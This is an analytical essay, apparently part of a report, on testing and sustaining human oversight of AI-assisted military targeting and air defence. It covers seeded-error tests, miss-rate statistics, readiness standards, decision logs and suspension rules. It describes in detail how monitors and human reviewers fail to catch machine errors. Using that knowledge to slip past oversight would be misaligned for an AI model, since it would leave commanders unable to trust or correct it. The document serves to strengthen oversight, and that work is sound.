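A unit can adopt the same principle with a written rule that nobody will be punished for an honest decision to stop the machine, even if it turns out to have been right. Commanders should still review these decisions, because in air defence an unnecessary stop can kill people. The purpose of the review is to find out what the supervisor saw and whether the display or training misled them.

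### Keeping the data current

At Minab, an analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but nobody corrected the target entry. Every shift therefore needs someone responsible for the data, with the authority to suspend an entry while its owner investigates. Rechecking a list of 1,000 sites every month, at 20 minutes per site, would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time jobs.

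The same person could log the software's mistakes and tell the crew about updates. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* proposes a similar role, a "Responsible AI officer" in each unit who would teach others about the technology and document system flaws and user errors, much as safety officers handle accidents. The log would give instructors realistic failures to use in their next exercises.

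Software updates can make a crew's earlier training wrong. In 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes the Navy's review, which found that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators who are proficient with older equipment. The crew should practise with each new version of the software before supervising it in operations.

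### A 24-hour roster

Suppose a post has one screen that someone must always watch. Two people take turns watching it, swapping every half hour, while a third approves actions and a fourth looks after the data, so four people are on duty at any moment. The table shows the resulting crew size, using illustrative figures.

| | Peacetime, 8-hour shifts | Wartime, 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to cover each week (4 × 24 × 7) | 672 | 672 |
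| Half-hour handovers for all four | 42 hours | 28 hours |
| Working week per person | 40 hours | 72 hours |
| Training per person | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Time left for the post | 34 hours | 68 hours |
| Absent through leave, illness or courses | 15% | 10% |
| Crew needed | 25 | 12 |

In peacetime, filling each place on duty takes about six people. By the same method, the review cell with 18 people on duty would need 112 people. The earlier figure of 76 did not allow for handovers, training or absences.

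The wartime crew is less than half the size and has little slack. If it lost three of its 12 members, the others would have to work about 90 hours a week to cover every post. Commanders would be tempted to cut training, merge two jobs or stop the half-hourly rotation. They should decide beforehand how many cases a reduced crew may handle, because none of these changes will be obvious on a chart that shows every post filled.

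### Training for a war that has already started

Armed forces have recently put more effort into general education about AI than into long apprenticeships for supervisors. West Point made humans and machines on the battlefield its theme for the 2024–25 academic year, according to Kahn and colleagues. In December 2025, the US Army created a career path for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. Both should help, but neither gives a supervisor hundreds of hours of coached practice on one system.

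The number of Maven users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so by September about half of them had used it for less than nine months. Many users may never review a target, however.

An army at war may not have 31 months for training. Long training is also wasteful if people soon move on. In a three-year posting, an officer who trains for eight months has 28 months left to serve, while one who trains for 31 months has five. In an eight-year posting, the second officer would have 65 months left after training. Longer training therefore depends on longer postings, which the Army's personnel system made difficult. The Israeli scheme reduces the loss by giving trainees other useful work in the battery while they learn.

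Another objection is that training is the wrong remedy. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittle and opaque systems are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It recommends certification before the military awards a contract. The objection is right where a display leaves out information, since no amount of practice would let a reviewer see it. But good design does not remove the need for training. After the 2003 shootdowns, engineers gave Patriot a setting that requires operators to consent to each engagement, and Hawley's team found that such changes gave crews new things to learn.

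Much of the useful training is also quick. A unit can brief reviewers on known weak spots at the start of each shift, run a short session with planted errors, and go over missed cases the same day. But it cannot give new crews the experience to recognise a failure nobody has seen before in just a few weeks. Until they have that experience, commanders can give them work in which mistakes do harm slowly and are easy to reverse, such as directing reconnaissance drones, and assign experienced supervisors to weapons.

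## Testing whether the oversight works

The most direct way to test a supervisor's post is to introduce known errors and count how many get through. The count should cover the person and the machine together, because the aim is to learn how many errors they stop that the machine alone would have let through. During the test, the crew should work at the pace and for the shift length they will face in operations.

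It is much easier to record that a reviewer was present than to test whether the oversight works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for roles in which reviewers cannot, in practice, judge independently. It proposes testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority, instead of relying on their presence. Research offers limited help with such tests because, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI either relies on artificial tasks and indirect measures or is largely conceptual.

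### Seeding errors

A seeded error is useful only if the tester is certain of the right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, in which the tester establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then changes one thing. To test a strike reviewer, the tester could take the file on a confirmed ammunition store and replace its latest satellite image with one showing playground markings. If the reviewer approves the strike, the tester knows which clue the reviewer missed.

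The protocol also compares neutral conditions with explicit audits. A tester could adapt this by having some reviewers work normally and telling others to look for mistakes. If reviewers spot the playground only when told to look, they have the skill and evidence to find it but lack the time or habit. If they miss it even then, telling them to be more careful won't help, and the display or training needs to change.

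Seeded errors can be easier to catch than the software's real errors. Suppose half of the nominated buildings have hidden roofs. The software errs on 18 percent of those and 2 percent of the others, so 1,000 nominations contain 90 errors on buildings with hidden roofs and 10 on the others. The reviewer misses half of the errors on buildings with hidden roofs and a tenth of the rest. If the tester divides the seeded errors evenly between the two kinds of building, the reviewer misses 30 percent of the seeded errors but 46 percent of the real ones.

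Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI in software security, proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

ratio = share of the machine's own errors missed ÷ share of independently seeded errors missed

Here the ratio is about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the seeded errors were a fair guide to the real ones. The article reports no experiment. To find the machine's own errors, a second team must thoroughly recheck a sample of real cases, but this also gives the tester realistic mistakes to seed next time.

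Testers should plant errors throughout the whole stream of cases, including the parts no alarm covers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that companies monitoring their own AI agents measure the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers catch. If an alarm flags 90 of 100 planted errors and the reviewers catch 80 percent of those, 72 have been caught. Reporting only the reviewers' 80 percent would hide the ten errors that the alarm missed and nobody looked at.

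Testers also have to count the sound recommendations that reviewers reject. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether adding known cases to a stream of breast scans helped people find tumours. It shifted their threshold for flagging a scan, but the evidence that they could tell tumours from healthy tissue any better was unconvincing. Researchers separate the two effects with a measure of sensitivity:

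d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound cases has a d′ of about 2.2. If the catch rate rises to 85 percent and the rate of wrongful rejections rises to 13 percent, d′ is still about 2.2. The reviewer has become more suspicious, which may be useful before a strike on a building, but is no better at telling good recommendations from bad.

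### How many seeded errors are enough

A crew that catches all of 59 seeded errors has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such errors. If it missed 5 percent, its chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at *n* = 59. To show a miss rate below 10 percent, a crew must catch all of 29 seeded errors.

If the crew misses one of 59, the tester can claim only that its miss rate is below about 8 percent. A test that allows for a miss has to be larger from the start, as the table shows.

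| Misses allowed | Errors needed for a 5% limit | Errors needed for a 10% limit | Chance that a crew that really misses 2% passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 46 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 89 | 70% |

The last column shows that a small test often fails good crews. A crew that misses only 2 percent of errors will fail the 59-error test about seven times in ten, so a failure doesn't prove that the crew is bad. If the tester decides to extend the test to 93 errors only after seeing a single miss, a crew at the 5 percent limit has a 7.5 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

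The calculation assumes that every error is equally likely to slip through. If nine people in a crew of ten catch every error and the tenth misses half, the average miss rate is 5 percent, but no one in the crew has that rate. Miss rates can also differ by type of error. Testing a crew with 59 mislabelled bakeries gives little evidence of whether it would notice a clinic missing from the map. Testing four types of error to the same standard takes 59 errors of each type, or 236 in total.

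### What the override rate hides

The override rate, the share of recommendations that the supervisor rejects, is the easiest figure to collect because the software already records it, but it is one of the least informative by itself. In a hypothetical case, two supervisors each reject 10 of 1,000 recommendations.

| | Excellent system, attentive supervisor | Poor system, inattentive supervisor |
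|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 4 | 5 |
| Sound ones rejected | 6 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong ones carried out | 1 | 95 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 100 | About 80 | About 5 |

Only the last row separates the two supervisors without waiting for the wrong strikes to come to light.

Ghanem recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and says an operator who never overrides a fallible machine isn't reviewing at all. That conclusion is reasonable over thousands of cases but unfair over a few. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an operator who handles 192 in a shift will see no errors in 83 percent of shifts. Matching rates also don't prove that the operator is catching the machine's errors. An operator who rejected 100 of 1,000 recommendations at random would match the error rate of a machine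 that is wrong 10 percent of the time, but would catch only about ten of its 100 errors.

### Testing at the real tempo

A crew that passes a test at a slow pace may fail at a fast one even if its judgment stays the same. Suppose one reviewer catches 95 percent of the errors examined in time, and the system acts after five minutes unless the reviewer vetoes the action. When cases arrive one at a time, the reviewer stops about 87 percent of errors. At 24 cases an hour, cases queue, most reviews finish too late, and the reviewer stops only about 37 percent.

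People's judgment also tends to suffer. In the simulated drone experiment, for example, busy supervisors destroyed far more cancelled targets. Testers also can't assume that a post that does well in one setting will do well in a similar one. In *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, Singh (2025) simulated several ways of combining people and AI to deal with roadside bombs. A seemingly harmless change, enlarging the map while keeping the density of bombs the same, greatly altered how some combinations performed relative to others.

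Errors also have to be about as rare in the test as in the job. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast-screening radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans, half of them with cancer, in a test session of about three hours and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six radiologists in the test.

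Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists knew that the second session was a test. This is another reason for anyone evaluating a post to distrust a short exercise in which errors are frequent. A crew that looked safe in such an exercise could miss more than twice as many errors on an ordinary day.

Realistic tests are slow. If 1 percent of cases contain a seeded error, a test with 59 errors requires 5,900 cases, or about 31 eight-hour shifts for one reviewer at 24 cases an hour. Ten reviewers could finish in just over three shifts each, but the result would describe the crew as a whole. A commander who needs an answer sooner can seed errors in a larger share of cases, but should treat the result as the best the crew is likely to do.

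### Time, awareness and workload

Catch rates show that a post is failing but not why, so testers need other measures to find the cause. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides response time into three parts: from the machine's action to the alert, from alert to review, and from review to fix. If most of the delay comes before the alert, faster reviewers will make little difference. For weapons, the clock should start at the first sign of trouble and stop only when the weapon has turned away.

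An average response time can mislead because it leaves out the cases where no one responded. Suppose supervisors have 45 seconds to stop each of 20 wrong actions. They stop 12 in time, taking 25 seconds on average, and don't notice the other eight. The 25-second average makes the oversight look effective, but the useful figure is the share stopped in time, here 60 percent. People can also get faster without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

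Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure situation awareness. The tester freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the operators what is happening. For an air-defence crew, the questions might be "Is the aircraft climbing or descending?", "Is it a threat?" and "Where will it be in one minute?", which test perception, understanding and prediction in turn. The tester then compares the answers with what the simulation recorded.

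SAGAT can reveal that someone has misunderstood the situation before they make a wrong decision, and it does not depend on people knowing what they have missed. But it relies partly on memory, so someone who sensibly looks up an altitude when needed may score lower than someone who memorises it. Repeated questions about altitude may also teach the crew to watch altitude. Endsley found that freezes did not measurably harm pilots' performance in her simulations, but testers cannot freeze a real air battle. Testers should report the three levels of situation awareness separately, because the aviators tested by Vogl and colleagues understood more but perceived less when they controlled the handoffs. They should also report critical items one by one, since a supervisor who knows nine facts out of ten would score 90 percent even if the missing fact is that the clinic is open.

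The usual alternative, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people to rate their own grasp of the situation. It is quick and doesn't require freezing the simulation, but someone who is confident and wrong can give a high rating. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made silent mistakes. Participants were often highly confident even as they missed these mistakes.

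Workload questionnaires have similar limits. The most common, NASA's Task Load Index, asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It works well for identifying which part of a job people find hard, but they normally fill it in afterwards, and their ratings may not reflect two very hard minutes in an otherwise manageable hour. Ratings can also fail to show large differences in performance, as they did for the radio task in Vogl and colleagues' experiment.

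Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can show changes from moment to moment, but they also respond to fear, movement or light. None of them has a threshold that separates safe oversight from unsafe. A calm supervisor may be in control or may have stopped paying attention, and whether they catch the seeded errors shows which.

### Standards and testbeds

ANSI/HFES 400, the main standard for judging whether a system is ready for its users, sets out nine human readiness levels. They match the nine technology readiness levels, which describe how mature equipment is. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, list the levels and report that the US Defense Department was adopting the standard. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research. Levels 4 to 6 run from trials of single tasks to a demonstration in a realistic simulation. Level 7 requires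 tests with representative users in the operational environment, level 8 requires approval in mission operations, and level 9 requires successful use with systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform.

Yalim and Handley propose that AI systems pass two checks at every level, one on the model and one on the people using it. That would stop a developer from advancing an accurate model that nobody can interpret.

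Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* presents the single number as an advantage because anyone can understand it. But the number shows how far testing has gone rather than how well people did. Two posts could both reach level 8 while one missed 3 percent of errors and the other 30 percent. The standard's draft text, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), lists accuracy, response times, errors, workload and situation awareness as common measures. But Handley (2025) notes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard provides no process for generating the data. A buyer therefore has to add a pass mark to the contract, such as "level 7, with fewer than 5 percent of seeded errors missed at 24 cases an hour".

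American test guidance addresses the supervisor's job more closely. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission. But its list of things to evaluate sets no miss rate that counts as failure, and "workload" on that list means the amount of work the system can handle, not the strain on its operator.

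The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers of on-the-loop systems to check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond effectively. These checks are sensible, but they will miss errors that trigger no alert. Some Central Command staff reportedly came to trust an outdated entry because nothing alerted them to the error. The guidebook acknowledges that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

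This guidance does not cover all targeting software. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and the manual excludes generative AI, so neither covers a language model that ranks targets. A companion guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), is broader and includes calibrated trust among the areas to test.

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a new simulator developed by researchers from the defence company Thales, the French air force academy and the US Air Force. The participant flies a Rafale fighter, attacks ground targets, refuels in the air, avoids missiles and works with a drone. Sensors record heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen in the front of the brain. In one mode the participant has no help, and in another the participant can switch on a simple autopilot. In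 the dynamic mode, an AI offers to take over and the participant accepts or refuses.

| Pilot-study average | No help | Autopilot | AI offers to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Self-rated alertness (0 to 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues do not state how many people took part. The averages are all consistent with eight flights in each mode, perhaps four people flying each mode twice. With three targets a flight, that would mean two missed strikes out of 24 with the AI and three with the autopilot. The paper also lists the flights in the order no help, autopilot, AI, then the same again. If the participants flew them in that order, they had the most practice, on average, when they flew with the AI.

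The experimenters did not have the AI make any deliberately wrong offers, and they report no figures for how often pilots accepted or refused. They measured awareness only by questionnaire. The results suggest that help from a working AI makes the job easier, but they can't show whether a pilot would refuse an offer that led into a no-fly zone. A few changes to the testbed's scenarios would make it possible to test this, which is worth doing because Paul and colleagues envisage letting the AI take control without asking when time is short.

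### What to record in operations

Test results go out of date when the model, the crew or the enemy changes, so the post needs continuous records. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) consider passive monitoring insufficient. They call for decision logs that others can audit, enforced review cycles and mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold.

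For each case, the log should record how long the reviewer took, which sources they opened, whether they changed their mind and how many other cases were waiting. The log can show a change of mind only if the reviewer enters a first judgment before seeing the machine's. It should also record the software version and the age of each source, so that investigators can reconstruct what the reviewer saw.

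These records are stronger evidence that checking has stopped than that it took place. An operator who approves a case after three seconds without opening a source has not reviewed it, but a three-minute approval may not have involved a review either. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often performed generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it. Seeding errors and regularly rechecking approved cases help to show whether the recorded activity catches mistakes.

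The unit should decide in advance under what conditions it will slow the system, narrow its use or suspend it, because people will be reluctant to restrict it during an offensive. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| What the records show | Response |
|---|---|
| The queue is too long to clear before the intervention window closes | Slow: hold new cases |
| Reviewers missed three of the last 20 seeded errors | Slow, and find out why before returning to full speed |
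| Most misses involve one type of target, such as buildings with hidden roofs | Narrow: send that type to analysts with more time |
| The supplier has changed the model | Narrow to low-risk tasks until the crew has been through a new test |
| A stop order fails in a drill | Suspend weapons that depend on it |

The second rule accepts some delay in catching problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. A crew that misses 5 percent of errors would trigger it in about 8 percent of sets of 20, compared with 96 percent for a crew that misses 30 percent. A rule triggered by two misses would catch problems sooner, but it would slow down the better crew in a quarter of sets, and commanders would soon ignore it.

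Suspending a system requires a fallback, especially in air defence. Under the Pentagon's manual, testers should support automatic ways to disengage a system and return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. For a Patriot battery, the safer mode could require consent for each launch. Senior officials reportedly bypassed the warnings before Minab, so the commander who wants more targets should not be the only person able to lift a restriction.

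### Seeding errors in live targeting

Live seeding gives the most realistic results because the reviewers are doing their real job. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use it for routine quality checks. In their study, none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted scan while at work. The researchers gave each inserted scan a fictitious name and number and blocked it from the official reports. A radiologist who tried to file a final report of an abnormality learned only then that the case was part of the study.

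There appears to be no published example of seeding false targets into live targeting, where a missed error is far more dangerous. If a unit seeded ten false targets a day and reviewers missed 30 percent, they would approve three a day, or 114 in a 38-day campaign. Only a software block would then prevent attacks on those targets. If the block failed once in 10,000 times, the campaign would have about a 1 percent chance of an attack on a place the testers had made up or altered.

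A false entry could also spread to other databases, much as the mistaken report on the Chinese ship reached people who did not know its origin. Reviewers who expect tests may dismiss a real warning or missile track as another test. These risks seem too great for a weapon that fires unless an operator vetoes it, so seeded errors belong in a simulator or on a console not connected to the launcher.

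For slower targeting, a safer method is to mix seeded cases with copies of recent real ones on a separate system that cannot send orders. Reviewers would spend part of each shift on this system without knowing which cases were seeded. They might work differently because they would know their approvals there could not lead to a strike. To check for this, an independent team could recheck a random sample of real approvals and compare the results with those from the separate system.

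### Independent audit after grave harm

Some failures are serious enough to justify suspending a system before a pattern appears in the records. Hudson (2026) proposes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend the AI system in comparable missions. An independent review of the data and the approval process would follow, and then a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once its service has failed more than an agreed amount. The comparison is imperfect because an error budget treats some failures as acceptable, while the proposed rule would apply after a single grave incident.

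The International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended holding reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending AI systems whose reliability, safety or legality is in doubt. According to Hudson, the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences targeting, but would not require a pause or a public account.

An enemy might invent or exaggerate a massacre to get a useful system suspended. Suspending it could also do harm if staff went back to slower methods with the same bad data. At Minab, turning off Maven would not have corrected the database, and might have removed a tool staff could later have used to check it. These are reasons to keep the suspension narrow, for instance by limiting it to preplanned strikes on buildings whose database entries nobody has rechecked, and to keep using the system to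 look for reasons not to strike.

These reasons are weaker when applied to the audit itself. The military withheld the findings of its Minab inquiry from nearly everyone, including commanders who were still choosing targets. Independent auditors with access to the logs could give other crews a seeded test case with the same target entry, warnings and deadline as in Minab, to test whether the procedure itself puts other schools at risk.
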